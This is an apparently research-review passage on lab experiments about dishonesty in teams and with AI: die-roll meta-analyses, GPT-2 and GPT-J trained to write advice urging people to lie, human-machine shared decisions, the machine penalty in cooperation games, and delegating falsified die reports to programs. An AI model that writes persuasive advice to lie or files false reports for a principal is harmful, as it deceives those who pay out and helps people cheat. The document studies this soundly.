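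The pooled data also suggest that the Jena pairs were unusually dishonest. Second movers across the 32 treatments reported matches in 52.1% of rounds, against 81.5% in Jena, and first movers reported an average of 4.19, against 5.02. So 81.5% is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary pair would report a match. The lower pooled figures don't mean that the original result was wrong, because some of the later treatments took place in the field or were designed to reduce lying.

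Every partner in the pooled studies was human, so the data don't cover teams with machines. Other meta-analyses cover related questions. *Committed Dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Karg and colleagues) examines how social commitment affects dishonesty, and *Academic dishonesty and its relations to peer cheating and culture* (Zhao, Mao and colleagues, 2022) examines the link between students' cheating and the cheating they perceive among their peers.

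### The trouble with averaging unlike studies

The sharpest criticism of this kind of research is aimed at a different meta-analysis, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), which covered people lying alone and used the individual version of the same score. They estimated that 52% of people lied in die-roll tasks and 30% in coin-flip tasks. In *Meaningless Means #3*, Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2023) objected that the studies differed in far more than the dice and coins, so the averages reflect only which studies researchers happened to run. One die-roll result came from 12 Franciscan nuns. One coin-flip paper, which offered people a chocolate for lying, counted 48 times because it included three versions of the task in each of 16 countries. Counting it once would have raised the coin-flip figure from 30% to 35%.

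Gerlach and colleagues replied that they had examined incentives and other differences between the studies, and that the share of liars was not their main measure. They accepted two coding errors and agreed that one study didn't belong. The corrections reduced the gap between dice and coins from 22 points to 20. They also agreed that controlled experiments are the best way to find causes, and that meta-analyses rarely give final answers.

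Much of the objection also applies to teams. The 17 puzzle treatments from one paper lowered the average for simultaneous decisions, just as the chocolates lowered the average for coins. Leib and colleagues' models allow for differences between papers, which helps with estimating the moderators' effects, but no adjustment can make 35.6% a natural rate of team lying, because the figure describes this collection of experiments. The moderators are best treated as ideas to test in experiments that vary one condition at a time.

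Selective publication could also distort the findings. Leib and colleagues found similar scores in published and unpublished treatments (37.2% and 32.9%), which suggests that it has little effect on the average. It may still affect the reported differences between conditions, because journals select for significant test results rather than high scores, as Bartoš (2024) points out in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*. Comparing scores can therefore miss the selection. Bartoš collected 286 test results from 99 of the articles in the 2019 meta-analysis and estimated that only 38% of the significant ones would be significant again in an exact repeat. In 11 of the 61 articles with several results, the results were too uniform to be plausible. Most of that research is about individuals, and Bartoš stresses that his estimates are not evidence against any particular article. He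 lists Wouda and colleagues' 2017 replication of the Jena experiment among the successful replications.

### The older studies of shared gains

Two older papers, Wiltermuth (2011) and Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2013), are often cited as evidence that people cheat more when someone else shares the gain. The second is now hard to rely on. Ayal and Ariely both state on Many Co-Authors' *Living #90*, a page about where the paper's data came from, that they never had the raw data for any of its three experiments and that no data are available for reproducing the results. Ayal adds that Gino was involved in collecting the data, while Ariely says he doesn't know.

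Two of the authors, Gino and Ariely, have had other work retracted. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn reported on their blog, Data Colada, that Harvard had requested the retraction of three of Gino's papers and that a journal had already retracted a fourth. A 2012 paper that Gino and Ariely wrote with others was retracted over concerns about fabricated data, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*. None of this shows that the 2013 data are false, but nobody can check those data.

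Ayal defends the finding itself. He cites work from other laboratories, including Weisel and Shalvi's and the pooled analysis, and says his own newer projects consistently find more cheating when others benefit. The pooled analysis is weak evidence that people cheat more when others benefit, because it mainly compares groups with one another and includes two treatments from the 2013 paper.

Wiltermuth wrote the 2011 paper alone, so the questions about Gino's data don't apply to it, and Leib and colleagues did not include it in the pool. The experiments in Jena, Bonn, Cologne and Munich don't depend on either paper. Dropping the 2013 treatments and the 17 puzzle treatments from work Gino co-wrote would raise the pooled average to roughly 40%. The comparisons between conditions exclude both papers because the data did not identify separate groups, but they include a die-roll manuscript by Della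 Valle, Gino and Piovesan.

The pooled data most weaken the claim that people lie more when more teammates benefit. Leib and colleagues cite the 2013 paper for this claim, but their own comparison of groups of two and three doesn't support it. Larger groups did lie more in the 2024 experiment, but every member had to agree to the lie, so larger groups also had more people to share the blame.

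## Experiments in which an AI advises or shares the decision

None of the pooled experiments had an AI as a partner. The simplest way to add one to the same tasks is to have it write a paragraph of advice and let a person decide what to report. In the experiments on shared decisions, the AI makes its own choice, which helps determine how much everyone earns.

### Advice to lie

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice*, paid 395 people to write advice for future players of the dyadic die-roll task. Some advisers could earn $3 if a first mover reported the true roll, and others if the first mover reported a 6. The researchers then trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on each set of texts so that it could write new advice of either kind. Another 1,572 people took part in the die-roll stage, where only first movers read advice. If the two players'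 reports matched, each earned 50 cents per point on the die.

First movers who read no advice reported an average of 4.22, well above the 3.5 expected from honest reports. Advice from GPT-2 that encouraged dishonesty raised the average to 4.99, an increase of about half a standard deviation. With GPT-2 advice that encouraged honesty, the average was also 4.22. Advice written by people had about the same effects when readers didn't know the source.

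How much this advice costs the experimenters depends on the second mover. An extra 0.77 points on the first report adds about 6 cents to each player's expected earnings if the second mover is honest, and about 39 cents if the second mover always matches the first report. The main analysis covers only first movers, so it shows that advice corrupted one member of a team but not that it corrupted the team as a whole.

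Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, repeated the experiment with 1,817 people who each reported one private roll alone, for 50p per point. One in ten received the money. The advice came from people or from GPT-J, a larger open-source model. Two coders who didn't know the purpose of the study checked that the texts were coherent and made a clear recommendation, and the researchers drew 20 of each type from those that passed. These were the results when readers didn't know who or what had written the advice:

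| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| Honest, from a person | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| Honest, from GPT-J | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| Dishonest, from a person | 4.58 | 38.9% |
| Dishonest, from GPT-J | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| *Honest baseline* | 3.50 | 16.7% |

Honest reports would average 3.5. In Leib and colleagues' experiment, dishonest advice from GPT-J more than doubled the excess over that average, from 0.48 to 1.09. They describe the effect as a 15% rise in reports, which understates the increase in lying because the baseline includes the 3.5 expected from honest reports.

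The two studies give no good reason to think that advice corrupts people more easily when they have a partner. The increase was 0.77 points among first movers in pairs and 0.61 among individuals, but 0.77 lies within the 95% interval for individuals (0.32 to 0.89), and the two experiments used different models, texts and currencies. Testing for a difference would require an experiment that gave the same advice to both groups.

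The finding that honest advice did not reduce lying is also less certain than it looks. Among individuals, the interval around the effect of honest advice extends about 0.3 points in each direction. Since lying had raised the average by only 0.48 points, honest advice could have removed more than half of the lying without the experiment detecting it. The same null result appeared with GPT-2, though, so a large benefit seems unlikely.

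### Disclosing the source

Advice from people and advice from the models worked equally well when participants didn't know the source. This isn't surprising, because the researchers had trained the models to imitate the human texts, and readers couldn't tell them apart. When offered a bonus for guessing the source correctly, readers were right 53% of the time in the GPT-2 experiment and 50% in the GPT-J experiment, no better than chance. The results from the groups that knew the source are more informative.

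In both experiments, some participants learned whether an AI algorithm or another participant had written their advice. The rest learned only that there was a 50–50 chance of either. Disclosure made almost no difference. Individuals who knew that their dishonest advice came from GPT-J reported an average of 4.61, compared with 4.59 among those who did not. The 95% interval for the effect of disclosure includes a reduction of at most 0.24 points, less than half of the 0.61 points that the advice had added. This result gives little support to the idea that labelling advice as AI-written protects people from bad advice.

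Everyone in both experiments knew that an AI might be involved, so neither tested how readers act when they assume a person wrote the advice, which is the situation disclosure rules are mostly meant to prevent.

The data also don't rule out a difference between human and AI advisers. Leib and colleagues measured how far apart honest and dishonest advice moved reports, then tested whether that gap was larger for human advice. When participants were told the source, the gap was an estimated 0.17 points larger for human advice, with an interval from 0.23 points smaller to 0.58 points larger. A true difference of half a point, which is within that interval, would be nearly as large as the whole effect of GPT-J's dishonest advice. So AI advice clearly can corrupt people, but it is still fairly uncertain whether it does so as much as human advice.

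After reporting, participants rated lying in the task on scales from 0 to 100. Among those who knew whether their advice came from a human or an AI, readers of dishonest advice called lying more justifiable than readers of honest advice did (41 against 28), more common (76 against 67) and more appropriate (34 against 26). The gaps were similar for human and AI advice. Participants also divided responsibility for their report on a scale where 0 meant it was all their own and 50 meant they shared it equally with the adviser. The average was 28 with an AI adviser and 27 with a human one.

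Leib and colleagues take this as a sign that people use advice from either source as an excuse. That is plausible, but participants gave their ratings after deciding, and someone who has just lied for money has a motive to say that lying is common. The ratings therefore don't show whether the excuse came before or after the lie.

### Newer chatbots

GPT-2 and GPT-J are early models, and each reader saw a single fixed paragraph. A current chatbot can ask what is bothering someone, answer objections and tailor its arguments. Leib and colleagues argued in the GPT-2 paper that personalised advice would probably corrupt people more. But the experiments measured what people do after bad advice, not how often an AI gives it. The researchers had trained their models on texts that recommended lying. A chatbot that a company has trained to avoid such recommendations might never give one, and then its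 persuasiveness would hardly matter.

There is some evidence on ChatGPT, though it concerns moral judgement more than cheating. *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023) presents work in which ChatGPT's advice influenced what people thought about the "switch" and "bridge" dilemmas, where someone must decide whether to sacrifice one life to save several. In three other experiments, about 1,600 participants in all had to choose between friendship and duty. An algorithm that drew its advice from convicted criminals influenced them as much as an impartial human adviser did, even though they knew the source of the algorithm's advice.

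The most recent experiment with live conversation, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), randomly assigned people to discuss a decision with a chatbot, discuss it with another participant, or receive no advice. The decisions were about generosity, and money was at stake. People preferred the chatbot's advice, but neither kind of conversation changed what they did. The paper cites Babin and Chauhan (2026), who instead found that people preferred human advice and that it made them more generous than AI advice did.

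The chatbot result doesn't overturn the earlier findings, because discussing whether to donate is very different from reading a paragraph that recommends a false report. Leib and colleagues selected texts with a clear recommendation, and only the recommendation to lie had an effect. The chatbot result suggests that merely talking to an AI before a decision may have very little effect. The 2026 paper still relies on the GPT-J experiment for the effect of dishonest advice.

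### A person and a machine as checks on each other

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *Algorithms as partners in crime*, tested the common assumption that a "human in the loop", a person who oversees an automated decision, will stop a machine from behaving badly. The machine in their study had a vote, unlike an adviser, which leaves the final choice to the person.

Their online experiments used a game about taking money, in which nobody has to lie. One player, the owner, has 10 units. Another, the taker, decides how many to take. Ostermaier and colleagues' presentation sets out four versions:

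- *The taker alone.* The taker requests an amount and gets it. The owner keeps the rest.
- *A machine as the check.* The taker and an algorithm each name an amount, and the taker doesn't know the algorithm's figure. The smaller amount counts.
- *A person as the check.* The rules are the same, but another person takes the algorithm's place.
- *The taker as the check.* The algorithm names its amount first. The taker then names one, knowing whether the algorithm's figure leaves room for it. Again the smaller amount counts.

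Suppose, with invented numbers, that the algorithm requests 8. A taker who thinks 5 is fair can enter 5, and the owner loses only 5. If the algorithm requests 4, the taker can't get more than 4. Either the taker or the algorithm can therefore limit how much the owner loses.

Takers whose requests were checked by a machine asked for about as much as they did when they decided alone or were checked by another person. They apparently didn't become greedier because they expected someone else to restrain them. Takers who were supposed to check the machine failed to do so. They knew that the algorithm's request would not hold them back, and they asked for more than takers who decided alone. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people exploited the machine's bad decisions when they were supposed to correct them.

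A purely selfish taker would ask for all 10 units in every version, because the smaller amount counts and asking for the maximum can never reduce what the taker gets, whatever the algorithm does. The machine's request therefore gave takers no new financial reason to ask for more. It must have changed something else, such as how much seemed acceptable or how much they felt the decision was theirs.

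The comparison can't show whether people took more because their partner was a machine. A human partner was tested only in the version where both parties choose without knowing the other's figure, so no taker had the chance to correct a greedy request from another person. People might have exploited such a request just as readily, and the B players in Jena who matched one implausible six after another give some reason to expect it. The result is good evidence that a person with a greedy machine takes more than a person alone, but no evidence that a greedy human partner would have been less tempting.

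Krügel and colleagues recommend letting the human decide and using the machine as a check. This protects the owner as long as the machine's limit is fair. If takers typically ask for 7 of the owner's 10 units and the machine allows only 4, the owner keeps 6 units instead of 3, even if the takers are no more ethical than before. But someone has to choose the limit, and a company that profits from the taking may set it higher.

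### Two deciders and a third person

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) came closer to directly comparing a human partner with a machine partner in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, a working paper that a journal published in 2019. In 2016 they had 399 people in Jena take part in a game with two options. The fair option gave everyone €10, while the selfish option gave each decider €12 and the recipient €2.

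In one group, a single person decided. In another, two people decided separately, and the selfish split took effect only if both chose it. In the third, a person shared the decision with a computer under the same rule. The computer made the same choices as a randomly selected decider from an earlier human pair, and the participants knew this. A second person received the computer's share of the money but had no say in the decision.

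The design varied only whether the other choice came from a person or a computer. In both cases, deciders had the same reason to expect that choice to be selfish, and their own choice affected another participant's earnings.

Kirchkamp and Strobel expected people to find it harder to pass responsibility to a computer than to another person because, they reasoned, a computer has no free will and can't weigh consequences as a person does. Before learning the outcome, deciders rated their own responsibility and guilt from 0 to 100. The table shows how ratings differed from those of people who decided with another person.

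| Rating | Deciding alone | Deciding with a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the outcome | +14.1 (p < 0.001) | −2.4 (p = 0.48) |
| Responsibility for the recipient's pay | +5.5 (p = 0.25) | −3.1 (p = 0.56) |
| Responsibility for the other decider's pay | – | +18.7 (p = 0.003) |
| Guilt if the selfish split took effect | +5.0 (p = 0.37) | +0.9 (p = 0.87) |

Deciders felt less responsible for the outcome when they shared the decision, and the reduction was about the same with a computer as with a person. Those with a computer scored roughly 16 points lower than those who decided alone (calculated by subtracting one column from the other). The only clear difference between the two kinds of partner was that deciders felt more responsible for the second person's pay when they shared the decision with a computer. This is reasonable, since the second person then had no say and the decider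 was the only human who could affect that pay.

Selfish choices were most common in human pairs, less common among people deciding with a computer and least common among people deciding alone. None of these differences was statistically significant, but that is only weak evidence of no effect. Each group had about 61 active deciders, so if around half chose selfishly, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 18 percentage points between two groups.

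A more awkward problem is that adding a second *person* made no significant difference either. In a small earlier experiment by Dana and colleagues, which Kirchkamp and Strobel cite, 26% of people chose the selfish option when deciding alone, and 65% did when two people had to agree. If the Jena experiment couldn't detect an effect of having a human partner, it had little chance of detecting a change when a computer replaced that partner. The responsibility ratings are more useful because they did show an effect of sharing the decision, and replacing the human partner with a computer didn't reduce it.

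### How the two results fit together

Krügel and colleagues describe people becoming a machine's accomplices, while Kirchkamp and Strobel found that having a machine partner made little difference. Much of this apparent disagreement disappears when we compare cases in which people had the same information.

Deciders in Jena didn't see the computer's choice before making their own, and the computer made no difference to them. The same was true of Krügel and colleagues' takers when the machine acted as the check on them. Takers became greedier only when they knew that the machine had left them room to take more. A machine's selfish choice can set an example only if people see it before they choose. They can then go along with it, knowing that the machine has already requested the money.

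The two findings also involve different comparisons. Kirchkamp and Strobel mainly asked whether a machine partner differs from a human one, while Krügel and colleagues' finding about exploitation compares a person who has a machine with a person who has nobody. Both findings could be true if having a partner makes people more selfish and a machine partner has the same effect as a human one. The choices in Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment point that way, but they are only weak evidence.

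Another possible reason is that a person collected the computer's earnings in Jena, so a decider could regard a selfish choice as a favour to someone. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, people were almost twice as willing to share money with a machine when a person received its payoff. If deciders in Jena still cared about benefiting the second person, the computer replaced a human decider but they still had a human teammate. An AI that earns nothing for anyone might have had a different effect.

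The visibility of the machine's choice seems the strongest of these explanations because it fits a contrast within Krügel and colleagues' experiments. The others depend on comparing two studies that also differed in games, countries and participants.

March (2019) reviewed 90 experiments and found that people act more selfishly and more rationally when computer players are present, and can often exploit them. But someone willing to take money from a computer may still hesitate to join one in taking money from another person.

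### The missing three-way test

No published experiment appears to have put individuals, human pairs and human–AI pairs in the same cheating game for a shared gain, though several come close.

| Experiment | One person | Two people | Person and machine | Lying for a shared gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weisel and Shalvi | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leib and colleagues, GPT-2 | No | Yes | Only as an outside adviser | Yes |
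| Krügel and colleagues | Yes | Only with the other's choice hidden | Yes | No, taking money |
| Kirchkamp and Strobel | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, dividing money |

The games about taking and dividing money can't replace the missing experiment, because someone who takes €12 and leaves €2 is openly selfish but doesn't lie. Reporting a false 6 is a lie, and people in the Zurich experiment were much more reluctant to do that than simply to take the money. Experiments on delegation, such as those by Köbis and colleagues, do involve false reports, but in them the machine reports in the person's place.

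The result of the missing experiment is hard to predict. People may feel freer to cheat in front of an AI partner than in front of a person. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* cites work from 2022 in which people cheated significantly more when they interacted with a machine than with a human, whether or not the machine had human-like features. But lying in the dyadic die-roll task is also a form of cooperation, and Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest that people may feel less obliged to return cooperation from a machine. A second mover might therefore report honestly after an AI reports a run of sixes, but feel obliged to lie in return if a person reported the same run.

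A good test could keep the dyadic die-roll task and study second movers. Every participant would see a sequence of numbers, roll a die in private after each one, and earn money for reporting a match. The sequences would come from the records of real first movers, and the researchers would use the same ones in every group:

- People working alone would see the numbers simply as targets.
- People in human pairs would see them as the reports of a human partner.
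- People in human–AI pairs would see them as the reports of an AI system that had learned to reproduce human play.

All three groups would need to see the same sequences of numbers because matching a six pays more than matching a lower number. Any difference in lying would then have to come from what people believed about the source of the numbers. To avoid deceiving anyone, the researchers could tell participants that they were playing with a partner's recorded reports and pay that partner afterwards.

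The design would also need to separate the effect of having a partner from the effect of benefiting one. In the ordinary task a false match pays two people, whereas an AI normally earns nothing. The researchers could run the individual and AI conditions twice, once with nobody else gaining and once with a passive person receiving the partner's share, as Kirchkamp and Strobel did. They could also run the human condition with a partner on a fixed wage. If lying rose only when another person gained, the cause would be prosocial concern, not the AI. If it rose with an AI partner even when nobody else gained, the AI's involvement would itself be giving people some kind of excuse to lie.

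That makes six groups, and they would have to be large. Half of the B players with aligned payoffs in Jena were brazen. Researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or some 2,300 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 50% to 40% when an AI replaced the human partner. The GPT-J experiment had 1,817 people reporting online, so a study approaching this size is feasible.

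Recorded reports would isolate the effect of a partner's identity, but they would leave out much of what a current AI can do. A further experiment could let people talk to a real chatbot before either side reported, with comparable conversations in the human pairs. The results would depend on the model, because a chatbot that refused to lie would prevent most of the profitable matches on its own, while one that began by reporting a six and sending a friendly message might make them more common.

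## Experiments on sharing rewards with a machine

When two people fake a match in the dyadic die-roll task, each can think of the lie as a favour to the other. A machine cannot benefit from money, so its share has to go to its owner, another participant or nobody. Who receives the share, if anyone, may affect the human partner's reasons for lying. It also affects how much the lie costs the experimenters, who save half the money if nobody collects the machine's share or if they own the machine themselves.

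Most experiments with machine partners don't tell participants what happens to the machine's earnings. This was true of 132 of the 160 experiments whose instructions von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) reviewed in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*. In 14 others, participants read that the machine earned the money, and in five that nobody did. An uninvolved person received it in seven experiments, and the programmer in two.

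### Who receives the machine's share

Von Schenk and colleagues tested whether this matters in an experiment with 1,198 people in the United States, 899 of whom made decisions. Some chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money with a passive partner, one of which gave them more. Others made similar choices in response to a kind or unkind move by their partner. One group had human partners. The other groups had a machine that imitated human play, and differed only in what they learned about the machine's earnings.

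| Who received the partner's money | Generous choices |
|---|---|
| The human partner | 29.9% |
| An uninvolved person behind the machine | 24.3% |
| The programmer behind the machine | 23.5% |
| Participants didn't know | 14.5% |
| The machine | 13.4% |
| Nobody | 9.4% |

Placing a machine between two people lowered generosity by about six percentage points. Removing the human beneficiary lowered it by another 10 to 15. The second drop is less surprising, because the money no longer benefited anyone. The first drop is more informative about attitudes to machines, because a person received the money with or without the machine.

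The researchers also estimated how much people cared about their partner's earnings. In their model, a person values an outcome at

(1 − w) × own earnings + w × partner's earnings,

where the weight w depends on who is ahead and on how the partner has behaved. For people who were ahead of a human partner, w was 0.35, so they would give up a little over 50p to raise the partner's earnings by £1. With a person behind the machine, they would give up about 31p. Without one, w was close to zero. People also stopped repaying kind moves when no person received the money.

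Participants who weren't told who would receive the machine's share tended to assume what suited them. About 42% of them thought nobody would receive it, compared with 18% of a separate group who read the same instructions but had no money to divide. Believing that nobody loses out makes it easier to keep the money, so this assumption may explain some of the selfishness towards machines in the 132 experiments that didn't say where the machine's share went.

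### Machines that act for a person

People tend to cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine, which researchers call the machine penalty. Two further experiments tested whether this penalty persists when the machine acts for someone who keeps the earnings.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five games in pairs. In each pair, ChatGPT could make one person's decisions, but that person still received the money. In four of the games, the main results were:

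| Choice | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperating in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picking the usual option in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |

In the fifth, people offered about 6% less when ChatGPT would decide whether to accept the offer. It made little difference whether the partner had chosen to hand over the decision or ChatGPT had been assigned it at random. Using seven questions to tailor ChatGPT to the partner's personality didn't raise offers.

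In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. In the stag hunt, cooperating is the best choice as long as the partner cooperates too. The stag hunt is more like faking a match, where the joint gain is also the best result for each player. The drop in cooperation in the stag hunt suggests that people doubted ChatGPT would cooperate, because someone who trusted it to do so had nothing to gain by defecting. In the questionnaire, participants also rated AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people.

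The drop disappeared when participants didn't know whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding. They treated these partners about as well as those they knew were human, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT. Partners handed 41% of their decisions to it. In the other treatments, each participant had to give one answer for a human and another for ChatGPT, which may have encouraged them to make a distinction they would otherwise have ignored.

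In *Exploiting the machine* (2025), Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues at Universitat Jaume I in Spain asked participants what they expected their partner to do. The answers help show why people defected, because someone who expects betrayal may defect in self-protection, while someone who expects cooperation and defects anyway is exploiting the partner. When participants played once, they cooperated equally with humans and artificial agents. When they played a fixed number of rounds, they cooperated less with the agents. They were also more likely to exploit an agent than a human when they expected cooperation, even though the agent was acting for a human counterpart.

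### Where the penalty disappears

The machine penalty differs between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 newly recruited people in Japan with 604 people from an earlier study in the United States. Everyone played one round of either the prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. In the trust game, if the first player trusted the second, the second could either give both players 70 points or keep 100 and leave the first with nothing.

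American participants cooperated significantly less with AI than with people, while Japanese participants treated the two alike. Americans also felt bad about exploiting a person but not a machine, whereas Japanese participants felt the same about both. The researchers had predicted that people in both countries would exploit machines. The experiment can't show that culture caused the difference, because the two samples came from separate studies and people in the two countries differ in many ways. But the difference is a good reason not to assume that the American result applies to people in general.

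The machine's own conduct matters too. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, had 1,152 students in China play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner. The partner was either another student or GPT-4 with one of three personas:

- The cooperative AI cared about both players' earnings and almost always cooperated.
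- The selfish AI cared only about its own earnings and usually defected.
- The fair AI cared about both but put itself first. It usually kept its agreements.

Partners exchanged messages before choosing. Students who knew what kind of partner they had cooperated with the fair AI about as often as with a human. They cooperated less with the cooperative AI, by about half a standard deviation, and less still with the selfish AI, by a full standard deviation. An AI that always cooperates is easy to exploit, and students rated the cooperative AI as less intelligent than a person.

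Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair AI succeeded because it behaved more like a person, generally cooperating but sometimes defecting. That is plausible, but the three personas also sent different messages, so the occasional broken promise may not explain the fair AI's success. Although students cooperated as much with the fair AI as with other students, they broke their agreements with it more often. They had agreed to cooperate with it in 87.5% of interactions, which was also more often than with other students.

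*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), the newest of these experiments, found no machine penalty once people could talk to the AI. In it, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another with the same partner. People paired with the AI cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% when they could chat before each game, and 85% when they could chat before every round. Human pairs who chatted before every round cooperated about eight percentage points less than people paired with the AI, although the gap had largely closed by the last three games. The experiment had no human pairs without chat, so it can't show whether there is a machine penalty when people can't talk to the AI.

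In this experiment, people almost always kept their promises to cooperate. Breaking a promise to a repeat partner can end a profitable arrangement, a risk the students in China didn't face because they never met the same partner twice. An office worker who uses the same chatbot every day is closer to the repeated game, at least in this respect. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) report in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* that rewards and punishments also helped people overcome their bias against partners they assumed to be machines.

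### Groups with one AI member

Adding an AI to a group of people may matter less than replacing someone's only partner with one. In *Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) formed groups of three people and a program. Some participants thought the program was a person, and others knew it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, each member received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally.

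Contributions began at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, whichever label the program had. The results from 236 participants rule out a label effect larger than about four tokens. People responded mainly to how much the group had contributed, and they rated the same contributions as socially appropriate under both labels. Mutzner and colleagues conclude that the norms that sustain cooperation work the same way when a group includes an AI.

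The design made a large difference unlikely, though. Each token in the pot returned 0.375 tokens to every member, and two of the other three members were human, so even someone who cared nothing about the AI would have been giving two thirds of the benefit to others to people they might care about. Participants also saw only the group's total contribution. Even the program's behaviour, which ranged from contributing everything to contributing nothing, had little effect on them, so their weak response to the label isn't surprising.

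An AI that talks can also affect how people in a group work together. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes an experiment by Nia Nixon and colleagues in which 80 undergraduates discussed whether to send a rescue team after a stranded climber. Seventeen groups had three students, and 16 had two students and an AI teammate built on Google's Gemini. The AI talked the most in all 16. Students in those groups took up each other's points less than students in the all-human groups did (0.065 against 0.098 on the researchers' scale) and felt that influence was less equally shared. They also reported a weaker sense of belonging (4.58 against 5.27), though this result was borderline.

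Having two students instead of three may explain some of this. The effect may also change as people get used to the AI. In *Out of sync* (2026), student teams worked with one of two kinds of AI teammate for five weeks. Teams with the "supportive" kind at first rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did, but later rated it higher. If an AI does weaken the bonds between human members, they might become less willing to lie for one another, but nobody in these discussions could earn money by lying.

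### From cooperation to lying

None of these games pays people for a false report. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, people could behave dishonestly, but the machine was the auditor and didn't share the gain. The cooperation games still suggest that if people feel less obliged to a machine than to a person, a machine's share of the gain should give them less reason to lie than a person's share would. Human–AI pairs would then lie less than human pairs under the same pay rule.

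In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo found that people performed worse when they worked with robots than when they worked with other people, especially under team pay, even though the financial incentives were the same. They attribute the result under team pay to a lack of altruism towards robots and a lack of social pressure from them. People who feel less altruism towards a partner should lie less on that partner's behalf. Less social pressure could either reduce or increase lying, because a human partner can push someone to join in a lie or make them ashamed of telling one.

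There is a problem with carrying the results over from sharing to lying. In the sharing games, helping a partner usually costs money, whereas a false match pays both players. When both earn €6, the model that von Schenk and colleagues used values the outcome at €6 whatever the weight on the partner:

(1 − w) × 6 + w × 6 = 6.

Giving less weight to a machine's gain therefore doesn't by itself predict less lying. The prediction also assumes that people add a partner's gain to their own when they weigh the money against their discomfort about lying. This assumption is reasonable, but the sharing games don't test it.

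Paying player B a fixed wage would give a clearer test. In Jena, B players on a fixed wage still reported more matches than honest reporting would produce, so at least some of them were probably lying to benefit player A. If a machine took A's place and nobody collected its earnings, the number of reported matches should fall towards the honest baseline.

Convenient beliefs could work against the prediction. People who want to keep money for themselves benefit from believing that nobody receives the machine's share, while people who want to lie benefit from believing that somebody does, because the lie then looks like a favour. Outside the laboratory, the money a machine earns usually goes to a company, and an employee who inflates a figure with an AI's help may see this as helping the firm. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by asking participants, before and after they have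 a chance to lie, who they think receives the money.

The machine penalty may matter more where partners can cheat each other. People who feel little guilt about exploiting a machine would probably undercut an AI partner's reports more often than the second movers in Rome undercut their human partners' reports, so fewer pairs would share the proceeds of a lie.

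## Experiments in which an AI carries out the task

In delegation, the AI follows a person's instructions and files the report for them, whereas in the sharing games it made its own moves. The person who delegates, called the principal, keeps the money. Most of what we know about cheating through delegation comes from a 2025 paper by Köbis and colleagues, which contains 13 experiments in four studies. More than 8,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

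### Three ways to instruct a machine

The first study gave 597 Americans ten die rolls on a screen and paid one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported only sixes earned 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to hand the reporting to a simple program, and they instructed it in one of three ways:

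- *Explicit rules.* For each number on the die, the principal entered the number the program should report.
- *Training data.* The principal picked one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. One set matched the rolls, one contained only sixes, and one sometimes overstated the roll.
- *A dial.* The principal chose one of seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

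A second study repeated this with 801 people, who could now keep the task for themselves if they preferred. In both studies, about 95% of the people assigned to report for themselves were honest. The principals behaved very differently:

| Instructions | Honest, delegation forced | Honest, delegation voluntary | Full cheating, forced | Full cheating, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules | 75% | 77% | 14% | 12% |
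| Training data | 51% | 47% | 40% | 39% |
| Dial | 12% | 16% | 29% | 43% |

About half of the participants delegated, whichever method they had. Köbis and colleagues had expected the training data and the dial to attract more people, because both let a principal cheat without explicitly asking for it. People inclined to cheat don't seem to have been especially likely to delegate, since people who chose to delegate were about as honest as people who had to. Even if everyone who kept the task had been honest, about 42% of the people offered the dial would still have cheated.

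The honesty figures for the dial need care because only one of its seven positions counted as honest. A person who set it at random would have looked honest 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. But random settings would also have put only 14% of people at the profit end, and two to three times as many chose it. The partial cheating category is doubtful, because someone who moved the dial one notch away from accuracy counted as a partial cheat but may only have wanted a compromise between accuracy and profit. Köbis and colleagues still found the same pattern when they relabelled the two ends, and when they compared the numbers reported instead of counting honest people.

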